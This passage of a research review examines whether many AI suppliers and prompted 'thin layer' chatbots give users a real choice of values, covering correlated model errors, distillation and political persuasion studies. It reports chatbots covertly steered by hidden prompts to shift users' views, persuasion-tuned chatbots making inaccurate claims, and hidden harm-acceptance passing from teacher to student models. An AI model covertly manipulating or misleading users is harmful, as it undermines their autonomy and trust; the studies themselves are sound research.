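independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, a hundred models are worth about two.

### Tests of the condition

Collina and colleagues tested their condition partly on AIs that differed only in their prompts. They wrote a prompt describing an imaginary user, an ordinary person with common sense, and had GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, rate 1,000 ethical scenarios in that role. They then reworded the prompt 100 times to create 100 imperfect "AIs". The best weighted mix of these matched the original ratings with 52% less error than the best single one. But the imaginary user ran on the same model as the AIs, so her values were already among those the model could express.

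A second test compared 100 prompted AIs with real people's average film ratings, and mixing them reduced the error by 71%. This is better evidence that prompts alone can add useful variety, although a model's inherited tendencies may matter little in judging films. In a third test, mixes of nine language models fitted individual Americans' answers to opinion polls better than the best single model did. Nobody seems to have used the same polls to compare nine models with nine prompts on one model.

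Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026), in *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, measured the range of values on offer more directly. They presented the same ten conflicts between safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity to 1,649 American adults and 23 models from six companies. In one, a user with little in savings has had a bad day at work and asks for a letter resigning immediately. The AI can write the letter, which counts as autonomy, or first go through the financial consequences, which counts as helpfulness.

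No model put autonomy or helpfulness first, although 37% of the people did. The models' values spanned only about 2% of the region that the people's values spanned. This figure makes the models' range look narrower than it is, because the region has four dimensions and the models covered roughly 39% of the range in each, which works out to 0.39<sup>4</sup>, or 2.3%, of the volume. Still, a user free to choose among all six companies would often have found no model with her first priority.

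Adding more models of the same kind would hardly help. By Mitic and colleagues' measure, two hypothetical AIs, one devoted entirely to honesty and the other to autonomy, would fit people better than all 23 real ones (an average shortfall of 0.074 versus 0.140). The researchers suggest that companies offer presets of this kind. An operator could try to create one with a prompt, but the study covered only the models' default behaviour, so it doesn't show how close a prompt would get.

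Grok differed slightly from the other models. Later versions gave autonomy less weight in five of the six model families, but Grok's newest version chose autonomy in 27 of 73 usable trials, up from 11 of 77 for its oldest. In Khetan and Khetan's political role-plays, seven of the eight models scored between 19 and 39 on a scale from −100 (conservative) to 100 (liberal). Grok averaged −7.8, though its scores varied too much to rule out a true average of zero. A company with its own model may therefore widen the choice somewhat, even if part of the difference comes from xAI's prompts.

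### How much the suppliers' models have in common

Users benefit less from a choice of suppliers if the suppliers' models make the same mistakes. When many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, researchers call the problem algorithmic monoculture. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised it in 2021. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each firm but leave society worse off than independent, less precise judgments would. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) applied the idea to large pretrained models, which cost so much that their makers need many customers to use the same one.

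*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, they agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13%.

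More accurate models had more of their mistakes in common. On the smaller leaderboard, a regression implies that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same wrong answer to about 74% of the questions they both got wrong. Coming from the same company added only 2 percentage points. An operator who switches from one leading supplier to another may therefore get a model that makes many of the same mistakes.

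A simulation of hiring shows how this can affect people. Each of 20 employers ranked applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If each employer ranked them at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model to rank them, about 20% got none. The equivalent for chatbots would be a user whom every product serves badly for the same reason.

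Kim and colleagues' method might also help identify a chatbot's undisclosed underlying model. Two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 did so 99.87% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public statement linking the two. A tester could compare Arya's wrong answers with those of likely candidates in the same way, as long as Gab's instructions don't affect its answers to ordinary factual questions.

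The evidence on models' values is more mixed than the evidence on their exam mistakes. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) cites a study that placed 96.3% of models in the left-libertarian quarter of the Political Compass. But *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models differed over international disputes. In the dispute over the Kuril Islands, answers from DeepSeek and Mistral favored Russia, while those from the other models favored Japan. Only GPT-4o and GPT-5, both made by OpenAI, had the same stance on every issue.

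The language of a question may affect a chatbot's political answers more than the choice of model does. *Clash of Languages* (2026) tested 11 models in 16 languages on 14 political topics and attributed five times as much of the systematic variation to language as to the model. Bilingual users might see a bigger change in the outlook of the answers if they switch languages than if they switch suppliers.

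The best-known claim that different models give similar answers comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (2025). It asked 25 models to "Write a metaphor about time", 50 times each, and reported that the answers fell into two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) reanalysed the answers and found one dominant comparison and many less common ones. It also found that the original similarity test was too easy to pass, since 20% to 32% of pairs that answered the same request with different ideas still counted as alike. Prompts that asked for variety reliably produced more of it, which is encouraging for makers of products that add only a thin layer to a shared model.

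### Distillation

Models can also become alike through distillation, in which a "student" model learns to reproduce a "teacher" model's answers. If the developer can see the teacher's probabilities, it can minimise

L = −Σ P<sub>teacher</sub>(token) × log P<sub>student</sub>(token)

where the sum runs over every token that could come next. Rozado's training examples rewarded RightWingGPT for a single correct token at each step, but this loss rewards the student for copying all of the teacher's odds. If the teacher opens its answer on taxes with "Supporters" 60% of the time and "No" 2% of the time, the student learns both figures. A company that sees only the teacher's text, as most customers of an API do, can train on a large number of sampled answers and get much the same result.

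A student model can pick up more from its teacher than the developer intended. *Imprinting* (2026) trained teacher models to be more accepting of harm, then used them to produce training data that contained no harmful requests and no refusals. Students trained on that data still became more accepting of harm. If political leanings spread the same way, a company that removed every political conversation from its distillation data could still end up with a model that shares some of the teacher's leanings.

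But distillation doesn't make an exact copy. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), distilled models produced stereotypes in response to harmless prompts more often than ordinary post-trained models did (10.5% compared with 4.9%), but they leaked personal data less in one privacy test (5.1% compared with 22.4%). *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) also notes that a student model can perform well and still differ substantially from its teacher.

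Suppose the new provider in the illustration had trained so heavily on the shared model's output that it ended up at (0, −0.2), halfway between its original position and the centrist product. The user at (0.3, −0.2) would again be out of reach, though only 0.19 away. Something similar may have happened when xAI distilled OpenAI's models for Grok.

### What thin layers can offer

Many users may not mind the habits that products on one model share. A user at (0.3, 0.6) in the illustration needs no independent provider, because a mix of 0.7 of the centrist product and 0.3 of the right-wing one matches her position exactly. Someone who wants answers on canon law that link to the text, or an answer about grief that mentions God, may be content with the underlying model's other habits. For such a user, different sources, tone or stated positions are a real choice.

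*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) provides some of the best evidence for this view, although its first result seems to count against it. The researchers showed 15,000 people in five countries several answers to everyday requests and asked which they preferred. One set of answers contrasted tradition and religion with reason and social change, and a second contrasted security with self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country. The English answers of 21 models fell almost entirely on the side of reason and self-expression, and matched only 41% of the preferences.

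The researchers then asked a single model to write four answers "that represent diverse values", without naming any. Averaged across models, the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one security-minded answer rose from 30% to 53%. Answers that one model wrote this way worked much better than ordinary answers from 21 models for teaching a model what different people prefer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models have already learned about other values but leave them out by default. An operator can change a default with a prompt. However, the researchers judged only the text of single answers, and the experiments on GPT-4.1 suggest that a prompted outlook may not extend far beyond the subjects in the prompt.

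Small groups can also afford thin layers. Computing for the second RightWingGPT cost about $110, or 11 cents per person for a community of 1,000. At Epoch AI's estimate, training Grok 4 would cost the same community $490,000 per person. Without thin layers, a small denomination or political movement would have no leading chatbot that reflected its point of view. A chatbot built this way may still be better than none, even though the supplier can cut it off or change it.

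### Opinions changed by a prompt

Two larger studies, published in December 2025 in *Science* and *Nature*, support Aldahoul and colleagues' finding that a few sentences of instructions to a model can change people's opinions. In both, researchers told existing models to argue for a position and measured the effect.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested 19 models in conversations with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Models told to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and models told to use facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. In one of the experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

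The researchers also built a second model to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would be most persuasive. This raised the small Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to 9, level with a version of GPT-4o. They class the method as post-training, but it works more like an output filter, and a small operator could do the same.

In the *Nature* study, each chatbot argued for one of the main candidates in a national election. A conversation raised Americans' support for the chatbot's candidate by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, and roughly a third of that increase lasted a month (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). In Canada and Poland, about one voter in ten switched to supporting the chatbot's candidate, compared with one in 25 in the United States (Myers and Rosenbluth, 2025, *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find*). In all three countries,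 the chatbots that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than the others, even though the researchers had told every chatbot to stick to facts.

AI has become more persuasive since. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that it was more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters. But in all these experiments people had agreed to a political conversation, and in the *Nature* study they knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025).

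Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a general chatbot for everyday use. For some of them, the researchers used a hidden prompt to make it argue against the person's view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The hidden prompt had few chances to work, since the chatbot never mentioned the policy to 40% of the people targeted, even after the researchers added features that encouraged talk about the economy.

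This result applies better to a general assistant with a hidden slant than to Arya or Magisterium AI, whose users often come to discuss politics or religion. But those users have mostly chosen a chatbot they already agree with, and in the *Nature* study chatbots strengthened existing support only slightly. Outsiders may be hard to convert. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people are less open to a chatbot's arguments when they believe it is biased. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that there is still no evidence of AI persuasion outside studies.

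The experiments therefore support only part of the case for thin layers. They show that a few sentences of instructions can matter to society, at least when people discuss politics with a chatbot. Whether the instructions give users a product that fits their values remains unproven, since a persuasive chatbot may instead shift users' opinions toward those it expresses. The experiments also cast doubt on the theorem's assumption that users draw the right conclusions from what an AI tells them. In the *Science* study, the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate, so a user who compared several chatbots might well choose the one that had misled her most.
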